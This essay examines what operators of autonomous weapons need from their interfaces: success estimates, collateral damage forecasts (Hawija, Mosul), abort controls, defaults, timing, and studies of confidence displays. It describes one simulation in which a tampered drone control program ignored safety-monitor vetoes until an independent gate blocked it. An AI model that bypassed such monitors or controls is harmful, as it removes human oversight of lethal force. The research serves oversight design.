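If only a hit would harm civilians, doubling the chance of a hit doubles both the expected harm and the expected military gain. Their ratio stays the same, so the success estimate doesn't help the operator judge whether the attack is proportionate. A more accurate weapon improves the ratio only when misses could also harm civilians. Even then, the operator can't calculate when the harm becomes excessive, because there is no agreed unit for comparing lives with military gains such as a destroyed radar.

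### Owning a decision without foreseeing its effects

The third step of the argument is that responsibility comes from foresight. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a case in which he was responsible for an outcome he did not foresee. He was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated enemy movement. He authorised his men to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

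Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. He had not foreseen the result, but he was answerable for it even without an accurate estimate. His sources also agreed with one another, and in that situation an interface would probably show a high chance of success.

An operator can also foresee an outcome without being responsible for it. For example, an operator may see that a drone is about to hit a bus but have no command that can reach the drone in time. Whoever launched the drone may be responsible, but the operator watching the screen has not chosen anything. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the operator can still change what happens.

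### Refusing an attack because the estimate is low

A low success estimate may justify refusing an attack. An attack with almost no chance of success offers almost no military advantage, so even modest civilian harm could be excessive. But a high estimate isn't enough to justify approving an attack, because the operator still needs to know whether the target is lawful and who else would die.

The radar on the empty hillside is a problem for this defence, because attacking it may be acceptable even though the chance of success is only 40%. Cases where holding back also endangers civilians are a bigger problem.

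In an invented example, an enemy crew is preparing to fire rockets that would kill about 20 people in a town. The operator has a drone with a 40% chance of stopping the rockets, and a miss would kill two people on average. Artillery has a 70% chance but would kill about ten people in nearby houses whether or not it stopped the rockets. If the drone waits ten minutes for a better angle, its chance rises to 80%, but the crew has a 50% chance of firing first, in which case the drone doesn't attack.

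| Choice | Expected deaths from rockets | Expected deaths from the attack | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call off the attack | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Use the drone now | 12 | 1.2 | 13.2 |
| Use artillery now | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Wait, then use the drone | 12 | 0.2 | 12.2 |

Refusing because 40% is too low would be the worst choice for civilians, and picking the weapon with the highest current estimate would be the second worst. Waiting is slightly better than attacking now, but only if the chance that the crew fires first is below about 56%. The interface would show 80% after the wait, but waiting has only a 40% chance of stopping the rockets, because half the time the drone would be too late.

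The legal test isn't simply a tally of deaths like this one, though stopping the rockets would presumably count towards the military advantage. A high estimate for the autonomous drone also doesn't settle which weapon to use, because the law requires attackers to consider others. The ICRC argues that the rules on precautions may require using a feasible alternative to an autonomous weapon if it would reduce civilian harm by letting a person intervene before the strike.

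A low estimate of success is a good reason to look for another option, but it justifies refusal only if the alternatives, including doing nothing, are better.

### How armed forces forecast civilian harm

Armed forces already forecast some of the harm that a success estimate leaves out. The US military calls this collateral damage estimation. An instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) describes a method based on weapons tests, observations from combat and physics-based computer models.

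Roughly, analysts work out the area around the aim point that the weapon could affect and look for civilian structures inside it. They then try to reduce the danger by changing the fuse, the direction of attack or the aim point. These changes can involve trade-offs. For example, a warhead that bursts in the air does less blast damage to buildings but is more dangerous to people outdoors.

If a risk remains, analysts estimate casualties from intelligence about who is there or from standard population densities. For example, when nobody can establish who uses a group of tents, analysts apply the density for poor rural housing. Under the 2015 instruction, a target whose casualty estimate exceeded a preset cutoff received the highest rating and counted as "sensitive", which triggered a separate review.

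| | Success estimate | Collateral damage estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasts | Whether the weapon will do its task | Harm to civilians and their property from the weapon |
| Depends on | The system's performance in these conditions | Weapon effects, nearby structures and expected population |
| Leaves open | Whether the task is lawful | Whether the target is lawful and the harm excessive |

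A collateral damage estimate would help when a truck is parked beside an apartment block, but not when an analyst has mistaken a clinic for a command post. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* points out that civilians also die because attackers misidentify the target, don't know that civilians are present, or don't anticipate what the weapon will do. The Joint Chiefs' instruction warns commanders not to treat the values as "ground truth" and describes the estimates as perishable.

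A forecast can omit much of the damage an attack causes. In June 2015, two Dutch F-16s hit an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, that reportedly held more than 18,000 kilograms of explosives. According to The Intercept (2022), planners expected the weapons to affect only one civilian structure, a shed. The explosives in the factory went off, and the US investigation, *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015), counted 136 destroyed buildings. The Dutch government says at least 70 civilians died, while researchers from two civil society groups and Utrecht University say at least 85 did.

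The estimating method did not cover secondary explosions. The US military's chief of targets for the region argued that nobody could have predicted their size. Sarah Holewinski Yager, a former Pentagon adviser on human rights, replied that planners could at least have known that explosives were present and roughly how large a blast might be. Her reply seems right when the target is a bomb factory. An interface could have warned that the forecast excluded explosives at the target, even if nobody could estimate their effect.

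A strike on a house containing explosives caused mass civilian casualties in Mosul in March 2017. CENTCOM's *Executive Summary of Army Regulation 15-6 Investigation* describes a single guided bomb, aimed at two snipers, that entered through the roof and detonated on the second floor. A coalition statement on ReliefWeb reports more structural damage than that bomb could have caused, and residues of explosives of a kind that Islamic State used. A success estimate for hitting the building could have been close to 100% and accurate without telling the operator about the explosives.

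In US doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff also state that collateral damage estimation should not be the "sole justification to impede or delay fires" on a legal military target. French joint doctrine from CICDE (2014) similarly describes it as a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework. This position makes sense when delay is dangerous, as with the rocket crew, but it also makes it easier to proceed when the forecast is bad and delay would do little harm.

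### Hiding behind the number

Another objection is that people can use a number to avoid blame. After Hawija, the chief of targets wrote that his staff had spent hours reworking the target to make its estimate "executable". He called the result "a perfectly accurate CDE [collateral damage estimation] call". His staff may have followed the method, but the method had become the standard for judging the attack even though it left out most of the explosion.

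Success estimates could create the same incentive. If attacks above 85% go ahead without much discussion, planners will look for ways to reach 85%. Some of these ways, such as waiting for the wind to drop, would improve the attack, but others would only raise the figure, such as defining success as hitting the truck rather than disabling the radar.

Removing the number also has drawbacks. The Pentagon dropped the casualty cutoff from its doctrine in 2018. Holewinski told Defense Daily that without a cutoff or something like it, there is no "forcing mechanism" for a conversation about how much civilian harm is acceptable. A recorded forecast also gives investigators something to compare with the outcome. The Joint Chiefs' instruction requires someone to tell the commander about the assumptions, errors and uncertainties behind the techniques used to reduce harm. A success estimate should probably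 come with the same kind of information.

McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, offers a way to answer the objection, although he doesn't discuss success estimates. He notes that the law doesn't specify a type or degree of human intervention, but requires that people be able to meet their own obligations. For that, they need enough information about the attack and enough ability to affect the weapon. When the weapon operates autonomously, he argues, their task is essentially to manage risk by watching for developments that would unacceptably increase the risk of a violation and responding to them.

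On this view, using probabilities is not evasive, since armies already accept weapons that nobody can steer after launch, and autonomy does not necessarily make an unlawful result more likely. But McFarland wants people to manage the risk of breaking the law, and that risk can rise while the success estimate stays the same, as in the example of the bus beside the radar truck. His account supports showing the operator the bus, but it gives no reason to treat the estimate as an answer to whether the attack is lawful.

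The account also does not specify how much risk is unacceptable or who decides. Until both are settled, people could use "we managed the risk" as an excuse just as easily as "the estimate was executable".

### What the operator must be able to judge

In its position paper, the ICRC considers complex swarms whose behaviour people could predict only as probability distributions tied to expected inputs. It doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of such a weapon, and concludes that the weapon would likely be indiscriminate by nature. This would be too broad as a general objection to probabilities, since artillery shells also land with some random scatter. It is more convincing for systems that encounter unexpected inputs, because the distribution itself may then be wrong.

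According to the paper, the person who activates an autonomous weapon must also assess every strike that might follow, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. A single estimate is not enough for this because, as with the calm and windy days, an average would hide the strikes that most need attention.

In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC defended requirements for predictability and reliability, which it treated as essential to meaningful human control but not sufficient for it. Besides the restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature, it wanted states to keep specific measures for human judgement and control and to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

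Reliable recognition isn't enough to make an attack lawful. A weapon might recognise soldiers correctly 99% of the time and still attack one who is surrendering. He is still a soldier, so the classification is correct, but the law now protects him. Someone has to notice that he is surrendering, and his status can change within seconds.

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that the human must fill three roles. The "fail-safe actor" prevents a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians or causing excessive harm. The "accountability attractor" is someone a court could hold responsible if the attack were a crime. The "moral agency enactor" makes sure a person, rather than a machine, makes decisions affecting people's lives, bodies and property.

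A success estimate helps mainly with the first role, by showing the operator that the system may fail. It is incomplete even for that role, because the operator also has to recognise the particular failure in front of them. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that a machine could outperform soldiers on average and still make disastrous mistakes that a person would have avoided.

They therefore want operators to have enough clear information to understand the situation, and an explanation of why the machine proposes a target. For an attack that people planned in advance, they would let a program select the target if an operator confirmed that nothing had changed that might make the attack unlawful, and then approved the target. The drone's operator would need a recent view of the road and the reason the software classified the vehicle as a radar truck. If the reason were "long vehicle with a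 raised mast", the operator could check whether the mast belonged to a radar or a crane.

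## Which options the operator has, and for how long

An operator who sees that the mast belongs to a crane still has to stop the drone. Whether they can depends on which controls the interface offers and whether those controls still work at that moment. For the loitering drone, a fairly full set would look like this:

| Option | What the drone does | What must be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve | Dives at the target | The picture is recent, and the operator has authority to attack this kind of target |
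| Refuse | Drops the target and searches on | The refusal arrives before the attack starts |
| Wait | Keeps circling | The drone has battery left and holds fire by default |
| Request another look | Changes its angle or turns its camera | There is time for the manoeuvre, and a new picture could settle the doubt |
| Change the target or limits | Replans its flight | The software can replan in the air, and the operator has authority to make the change |
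| Abort | Breaks off its dive | The drone still has the height to pull out and somewhere safe to go |
| Take manual control | Follows the operator's steering | The link is fast and continuous, and the operator can fly the drone |

All of these except waiting need a working link and enough time for a command to arrive.

An operator who presses "approve" also needs to know whether that covers one attack or every attack on the target for a set time. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) simulated a coastal defence against small drones in which an approval stayed valid for 15 seconds. During that time, the software could issue a new mission against the same target whenever the sensors reconfirmed it. In an early version, each new mission went to the nearest interceptor, so two interceptors chased one target and collided. The researchers fixed this by assigning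 each target only once.

An operator's authority can vary from place to place. In *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems*, Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere (2026) note that most EU member states allow authorised detection of drones but reserve active measures against them for the military or specialised police. They want the interface to show which actions the operator may legally take at that site and to refer any others to the competent authority. A weapon's interface could similarly let a junior operator shrink the search area but not enlarge it.

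Designers can easily leave out the options in the middle rows of the table. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) distinguishes temporary interventions from an emergency stop, which ends the process. Its main example is a self-parking car. The driver can pause it while children pass, steer it herself for a while, or make it turn sooner to avoid a tree, and afterwards the car resumes parking. If the only control on a weapon is an abort that wastes the drone, an operator with a small doubt may let the attack continue, even though another look might take only a minute.

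### Why a dead button is worse than no button

Suppose the drone has an abort button, but a hill blocks its radio link during the dive. If the commander had known that nobody could abort during the dive, they might have chosen an emptier road or not launched at all. When a bus appears, the operator, who doesn't know the link is blocked, presses the button and waits for the drone to turn instead of radioing a warning to troops near the road. The operator may later get the blame because the log shows that they had an abort button.

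*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a score for human control in which an abort earns 1 if a designated operator can use it continuously, 0.5 if it needs a channel that may be unavailable, and 0 if it doesn't exist. The 0.5 is reasonable for comparing designs in advance, but during an attack, an operator who wrongly believes the channel is open may be worse off than one who knows there is no abort.

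An abort button can also fail when the link is working. Borghoff and colleagues tampered with a simulated drone's control program so that it flew towards a building and ignored vetoes from an automatic safety monitor. The drone hit the building in all ten runs when the control program had to apply the vetoes, but stopped about six metres short every time when a separate gate blocked the unsafe commands. An operator's abort command would similarly need to work independently of the software it is supposed to stop.

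The interface could detect a dead link by exchanging a short signal with the drone every second, and disable the button when the replies stop. If the link is patchy, a command with a one-in-three chance of arriving is still worth sending, so it would be better to label the button "may not arrive" than to disable it. After the operator presses the button, the display should show whether the drone has received the command and whether it has turned away.

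Such checks also need a reliable clock. In a bench test, Borghoff and colleagues stopped the sensors that fed the safety monitor. The monitor flagged the old readings after about five seconds when the clock was running, but never flagged them in any of ten runs with the clock frozen.

### What happens if the operator does nothing

Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law, opens an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point with a hypothetical drone strike. A Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote area and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in 15 seconds. It sends the operator a request to authorise a strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deciding whether to approve it. The drone strikes with one second left, killing six noncombatants.

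The operator has only a veto, but the message looks like a request for approval, so they may well believe that nothing will happen while they think. A message such as "Strike in 14 seconds unless you refuse" would make the default clear, though it wouldn't give them more time.

Trabucco argues that the public would be wrong to focus only on this operator, because developers designed the system and a campaign planner authorised it to strike in remote areas. That seems right, since someone decided beforehand that the system would attack unless the operator objected, and had longer to consider that decision than the operator's 15 seconds. Trabucco also argues that requiring the operator to approve every attack gives up some of the speed that autonomy offers. But without that requirement, the system can attack when the operator is undecided, distracted or cut off.

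The coastal defence simulation had the opposite default, so no interceptor flew without approval. When approval came 0, 5 or 10 seconds after the first confirmed threat, the software released a mission in all 20 runs at each delay. With a 20-second delay, it never did. The intruder was in the camera's view for about 8.5 seconds and each confirmation stayed valid for another 10, so after about 18.5 seconds no valid threat was left to approve. The "supervisor" was a program with a fixed delay, so the experiment did not measure how long a person needs to decide.

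Holding fire is usually the better default when someone can try the attack again, because the drone may find the radar truck tomorrow but nobody can undo six deaths. When a missile is approaching a ship, there may be no time for anyone to approve firing, and holding fire could kill the crew.

The default also matters when the link fails. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes weapons that use autonomy as a fallback when direct control breaks down. One is the South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile, which can reportedly lock on to fixed targets in an emergency "without operator intervention". If such a weapon goes on to complete its attack, jamming cuts off the operator's control without stopping the weapon. An attack can also take longer than intended. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) found it unclear, under the US policy of the time, when a person could override a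 weapon in that situation.

### Six seconds to judge

Suppose, with invented delays, that the drone's request takes two seconds to reach the operator, the operator needs five seconds to read it, and the answer takes two seconds to return. For a 15-second window:

| Event | Seconds after the drone sends its request |
| --- | --- |
| The request appears on the screen | 2 |
| The operator finishes reading | 7 |
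| Last moment to send an approval | 13 |
| The window closes | 15 |

The operator has six seconds, from 7 to 13, to judge whether the attack is lawful and sensible. If the link delay doubles to four seconds each way, they have two seconds. In Trabucco's scenario the drone strikes at second 14, so with the original two-second delay a refusal would have to be sent by second 12, when three seconds remain and the operator is still deliberating.

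This overstates the time the operator has, because it ignores the weapon's flight time. If a missile takes eight seconds to arrive and has to hit before the vehicle reaches the houses, the operator would have to answer two seconds before finishing the message. A better screen layout can't fix that, so the planner has to find a longer window, shorten the message or give up the attack.

The operator may not have time for "another look" either. Doroftei and colleagues recommend letting operators replay the last 15 to 30 seconds of a track, but at normal speed the replay would use up the whole window. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) quotes a participant who waited 10 to 20 seconds when a robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself. A habit of waiting that long is sensible with an exploring robot but would be disastrous with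 a weapon that attacks by default.

#### The last moment for a safe abort

After approval, the operator has a new deadline for aborting the attack. Suppose the dive lasts 12 seconds and the drone must start pulling out at least three seconds before impact. With a two-second link delay, the operator must send the abort within the first seven seconds. A countdown to impact would still show five seconds when it became too late to abort.

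The operator's picture is also two seconds old. If the operator takes two more seconds to notice a bus and press the button, they can save it only if it appears in the first three seconds of the twelve-second dive.

A display of the last safe abort would count down to the moment by which the operator must send the abort command, and then show what is still possible. For example, the drone might no longer be able to climb away but still have another second to steer into an empty field. The display would be most useful before approval, because the operator could learn how final the decision is from a message such as "you can abort for seven seconds after this". An operator who expects traffic might then ask for a shallower approach that leaves more time to pull out.

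The deadline would have to allow for commands that take longer than average. If one command in 20 takes four seconds instead of two, a cautious display would end the countdown at five seconds rather than seven. The display would also have to use the drone's real stopping distance. Borghoff and colleagues' simulated drones needed about four metres to stop from five metres per second, so the researchers set the drones' veto to trigger 10 metres from an obstacle instead of the default 1.5.

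A countdown could also make people hurry. Borghoff and colleagues cite research by Hermanns and Teubner in which time pressure made people worse at telling correct AI answers from faulty ones, particularly in complex tasks. A trial should therefore check whether the countdown improves operators' decisions to abort or only speeds them up.

#### Several requests at once

In the 15-second example, the operator has 11 seconds to answer a request after seeing it. If two requests arrive together, reading them takes 10 seconds, which leaves one second to judge both. A third request would expire unread, and under the Reaper's default, the drone would then carry out the attack.

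Spacing out the requests helps only if the gaps are long enough. If a request arrives every eight seconds and the operator uses all the available time on each, they soon have only three seconds to judge each one. Doroftei and colleagues report that evaluators recommend testing counter-drone systems with tens of simultaneous tracks. Grouping alerts and putting the most urgent first can reduce the time spent searching, but someone still has to read each request.

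*GURU* (2026) argues that one person entering commands one at a time cannot keep up with the routes, collisions, objectives and broken links of a whole team of aircraft. It proposes letting the aircraft handle those and leaving the operator to handle the mission's intent, constraints, exceptions and authorisations. This removes much of the operator's work, but the operator still runs out of time if several aircraft need authorisation at once.

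### What pilots and designers have found

For *Avoiding automation surprise* (2025), Grindley, Phillips and colleagues interviewed nine drone pilots, five from the Royal Air Force and four from commercial organisations. The pilots had flown medium or large drones for an average of 527 hours. Each described one occasion when they had stepped in during automated flight and one when the system had prompted them to. The events happened during test flights or on the way to or from surveillance missions, so none involved a decision to strike.

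Three of the pilots stepped in on their own initiative to avoid bad weather, and three did so to deal with a fault the system hadn't yet reported. An interface that offers options only after an alarm would have offered them too late for those faults. Pilots said old or incorrect data could be hard to notice, and Grindley and colleagues recommend that the system detect and report it. They also recommend showing trends, since a falling line is easier to notice than a small drop in a number.

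Manual control was less useful than it sounds. Some pilots took control when they no longer understood what the automation was doing, which is a difficult time to start flying. Others commonly said they had to keep relying on the automation because they couldn't fly the aircraft manually. For such aircraft, a "take manual control" button would falsely reassure pilots unless it let them do something simpler, such as set a height or heading.

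The researchers asked only about events that hadn't ended in a crash or another bad outcome, so the interviews can't show how often pilots intervene too late. The interviews are good evidence of what pilots look for when they intervene, but nine people's memories can't establish which display works best.

The published design that comes closest to showing operators both a success estimate and their options is from the German Aerospace Center. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a screen for a fighter pilot who manages several drones. In its example, eight drones are to strike an airfield when a surface-to-air missile system appears near the runway. The expected success rate of the current plan drops, and the software proposes two alternatives. The pilot sees all three plans side by side with their success rates, and can compare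 on a map which drone would attack which target.

The success rate is probably not a calibrated probability. In one illustration, a plan has 60% compliance with the mission's objectives, 80% risk and a 40% success rate. The paper says compliance and risk produce the success rate but gives no formula. The numbers would fit a simple average of 60% compliance and 20% safety (100% minus the risk).

The part of the screen that is always visible covers the risk of a mishap and risks to the pilot, the drones and friendly forces. It has no separate entry for civilians, although Ernst and colleagues say the human is crucial if a plan needs ethical review. The screen also shows when each task would take place, but the paper describes no deadline for choosing a plan. A pilot could spend ten seconds comparing two plans and find that one was no longer possible.

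Fighter pilots helped design the interface, but it has not yet been tested with them. In earlier simulator studies of the same display style, airline and drone pilots accurately identified abnormal system states. These results support the coloured icons more than the comparison of plans, because noticing that something is wrong is easier than choosing between two attacks.

Doroftei and colleagues discuss counter-drone displays, drawing on simulations, operational systems and trials in a European project. They say operators may have only a few tens of seconds to detect, classify and respond to a drone. They favour markers that fade as a track gets older and a single action that points a camera at the selected object, so that looking again takes much less effort. They report that such features helped operators understand and act faster. However, they describe only general patterns, to protect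 the trial participants' anonymity, and give no participant numbers or effect sizes.

### Control set before launch

If the operator can't answer in time, they may have to exercise control earlier. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients say what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. A commander would work with lawyers, engineers and other experts through simulations that slow down fast operations and speed up slow ones so that people can follow them. The resulting directive would state which missions and conditions the commander authorises, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, who is responsible for what, and what the system must record.

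Devitt argues that people who supervise machines that act faster than they do lose their sense of agency, and may avoid intervening for fear of blame. Planning ahead gives them time to think. Their consent would count only if they had the relevant facts, as with a patient's consent to treatment.

Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives have helped some patients, but she cites extensive evidence that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because clinical conditions change quickly. She replies that engineers can restrict a machine to a few functions that people can plan for. That works better for a torpedo sent to disable a ship than for a drone over a road. There is also a moral difference between a patient accepting risks to their own body and a commander accepting risks for people on the road who haven't consented.

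*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from mission command, the military practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them work out how. They argue that constant supervision is slow and gives an enemy a radio link to attack. In their fictional example, a driverless vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour, the vehicle's message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour. The commander's approval arrives when the vehicle is already partway along.

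Hepworth and colleagues present this as good initiative within the commander's intent, and for an ambulance it probably is. But the limit failed when nobody could enforce it. If a drone left its permitted area because it couldn't reach its commander, and killed people there, later approval wouldn't undo the deaths. A directive for a weapon has to specify which limits still apply when it loses contact with its commander.

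Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that a weapon nobody can supervise or recall may still be under meaningful human control. He calls such a weapon "will-extending" if the user understands it well enough to foresee the likely results and sets its limits accordingly. For example, the user of an anti-tank weapon that might confuse tanks with bulldozers could keep it away from building sites, launch it at night, require several sensors to agree and make it deactivate after an hour. By contrast, a person who approves whatever a machine recommends may be "offloading" their will, even though they press the button for every strike.

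This argument is persuasive about habitual approval, and it explains why a careful planner can have more control than a hurried operator. But conditions can change after launch. Wood accepts this, and replies that they can change even while a bullet is in the air and that nobody fully controls outcomes.

The longer a weapon takes to reach its target, however, the more likely civilians are to arrive before it hits. Suppose civilian vehicles pass the radar truck at random, on average once every 20 minutes. The chance that at least one arrives is about 1 in 600 during a two-second flight, 39% over ten minutes and 95% over an hour. Once the weapon can no longer be recalled, nobody can meet the duty to call off an unlawful attack. Wood says that precautions will probably need to be more extensive as the time and distance between launch and impact grow. On a busy road, the only adequate precaution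 may be not to launch a weapon that nobody can recall.

Permission that expires would reduce the problem. The coastal defence software already discards old sightings and approvals. A loitering drone's permission to attack could lapse after ten minutes unless someone checked the road and renewed it. An army that expected jamming would want permissions to last longer, since renewals might not get through, but the drone could then be acting on older information about the road.

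## Whether showing confidence improves reliance

An operator can have an accurate success estimate and a working abort button and still use them badly. Reliance is appropriate if the operator follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. An operator who approves every attack the drone proposes won't miss a real radar by hesitating, but also won't catch any of the drone's mistakes.

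Researchers have mostly tested confidence displays on pilots, students and online volunteers, in tasks that involve no weapon. No published trial appears to have measured how well operators perform with a weapon interface that shows both a success estimate and the options still open.

### Pilots, riflemen and radar images

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other half saw continuous updates of its confidence. Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

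This is good evidence for a display that changes from case to case, because the comparison group also had some information about reliability. But a pilot can notice that the aircraft isn't recovering and try something else, while a drone operator may get no such hint before impact.

Telling people only the average reliability can also help. In 2009, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested 24 people on a simulated combat identification aid, which helps soldiers avoid shooting their own side. A device on the rifle sends a signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers. If no answer comes, the aid shows "unknown", which could mean an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and told half the participants what it was. Those participants adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than the others as the reliability changed.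 As with the drone's detector, though, a stated reliability is correct only for one mix of friends and enemies.

A confidence display can also make people see targets that aren't there. Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each. An aid then gave its confidence that the image contained an enemy target, as a coloured bar with a percentage. These are the results for the poor-quality images:

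| Aid's confidence | Empty images in which students reported a target |
| --- | --- |
| 75% | 81% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 25% | 41% |
| No aid | 57% |

Some of this is sensible. Three quarters of the images rated 75% did contain a target, so a student who wanted to be right as often as possible should have leaned towards "target". Empty images with that rating were rare, so they produced only about five false alarms per 24 images, against about seven at 25% confidence. But the students faced no penalty for false alarms. If an operator leans the same way, they are least likely to catch the mistakes the system makes confidently.

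Spain and Bliss also told some students that the aid was highly advanced and others that it was obsolete, although both groups received equally good advice. On poor images rated 50%, students with the "advanced" aid reported targets in 68% of empty images, compared with 58% for the others. A manufacturer's sales pitch could presumably influence how operators read the same number in a similar way.

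### An indicator that people ignored

In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) had online volunteers fly a simulated drone along a road to look for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could leave the inspection to the drone or examine the picture themselves, which took longer. The drone was right 90% of the time until a thunderstorm began, and then only 50% of the time. An indicator showed the drone's reliability throughout, and the volunteers knew that people got 75% right on average.

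Volunteers who had only the indicator barely changed their behaviour. They inspected 15% of checkpoints themselves in good weather and 22% in the storm, a difference that could easily be chance. Four other groups also received a cue if they chose the drone's inspection during the storm and had done so at least once at the previous two checkpoints. The best cue was a message beside the button that read "This choice might not be a good idea." Volunteers who got this message inspected 17% of checkpoints themselves in good weather and 63% in the storm. Those who got a red warning triangle, a falling tone or a drone with cartoon eyes inspected between 37% and 42% themselves in the storm.

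In the storm, volunteers who got the written message were right 72% of the time, compared with 60% for those with no cue. That is about what their choices would predict, since manual inspections were about 86% accurate. Accuracy did not differ to a statistically significant degree among the five groups, but the message significantly improved a related measure of how well people and the drone together told potholes from intact road. *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, by Okamura and Yamada, reports a companion experiment with 70 people in which a simple cue also helped those who trusted the drone too little.

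These results may overstate how much the cues help. The main experiment lost 78 of its 194 volunteers, who flew the drone off the route and ran out of time. The software also had accurate information about when a person would do better than the drone, because the researchers controlled the weather. A weapon's interface would have to estimate both the weapon's reliability and the operator's. If either estimate were wrong, a persuasive message could lead the operator to abandon a correct decision.

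### Robots that report their own limits

The robot study by Conlon and colleagues tested whether a report before the mission helps. They paid 155 people online to get the simulated robot across its grid of craters. Participants could drive the robot, let it drive itself or abort. On some tasks, a one-sentence report above the map gave one of the robot's five confidence labels. The robot ended up in a crater significantly less often on tasks with a report than on tasks without one, and participants aborted more of the tasks with a report.

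Aborting isn't always the right choice. Participants started each task with five bonus points and lost all five if the robot fell into a crater, three if they aborted, and a tenth of a point for each move they made themselves. Compared with letting the robot drive, aborting saved points on average only when the robot's chance of failing was above 60%. Conlon and colleagues also gave some participants random reports, but left them out of the statistical test of whether reports reduced failures. The test therefore shows that real reports reduced failures compared with no reports, but not whether they did so compared with random ones.

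The evidence on image classifiers conflicts. Ingram and colleagues (2021) found that showing people a classifier's confidence did not increase their trust in it. Their trust depended mostly on the classifier's accuracy. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, suspected that showing confidence had failed to increase trust because the scores were the classifier's own class probabilities. They compared class probabilities with scores from a second neural network trained to predict when the classifier would be right.

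Sixteen engineers and scientists from the researchers' own laboratory worked with both versions, on 50 images each. The classifier was 80% accurate either way. In the first round, with eight people:

| Average per session | Class probabilities | Learned self-assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine errors that people left uncorrected | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

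People caught roughly half of the machine's ten or so errors per session when shown class probabilities, and roughly three quarters when shown learned self-assessment. They also reported 34% higher trust with learned self-assessment, and eight other people in a second round reported 52% higher trust.

The participants didn't see the confidence score until they had decided whether to step in. Before that, they saw the image and a message about whether the machine needed help. The experiment is therefore better evidence for well-timed requests for help than for putting a percentage on the screen. The task was also easy for a human supervisor, because anyone can tell a clear picture of a horse from one of a ship. An operator looking at a blurred vehicle through a drone's camera may not be able to identify it either.

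### Probabilities on puzzles and logic questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of help on two tasks, using questions chosen so that the AI was right on six out of ten.

In the first task, 100 people in five groups solved visual puzzles with a missing panel. People without AI got 24.6% right, while the four groups that saw the AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding probabilities, a heatmap or an AI-written explanation to the answer made no significant difference to accuracy. People who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors and people who saw explanations corrected 16.2%, but the differences between groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

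In the second task, 80 people in four groups answered logic questions from a law school admission test, and AI-written explanations worked best:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when AI was right | Corrected AI when wrong | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
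| Explanation by AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw probabilities scored below the 60% they would have got by always copying the AI. Even with the best explanations, people left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated the accuracy on the visual puzzles if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and otherwise kept the person's. It would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the people who saw the probabilities. Such a rule might suit puzzles, but a weapon that used it would attack without an operator's approval whenever the AI's confidence was high enough.

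Other recent trials give little support to showing confidence scores alone. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people who answered questions with AI companions and found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict when they switched answers. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people, who were slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI was more certain. Explaining the AI's uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

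*CRiDiT* (2026) showed 15 people a score for the machine's trustworthiness, an estimate of their own trust in it, and the gap between the two. The study had no comparison group without these figures, so it can't establish whether seeing them helped.

### Why the results differ

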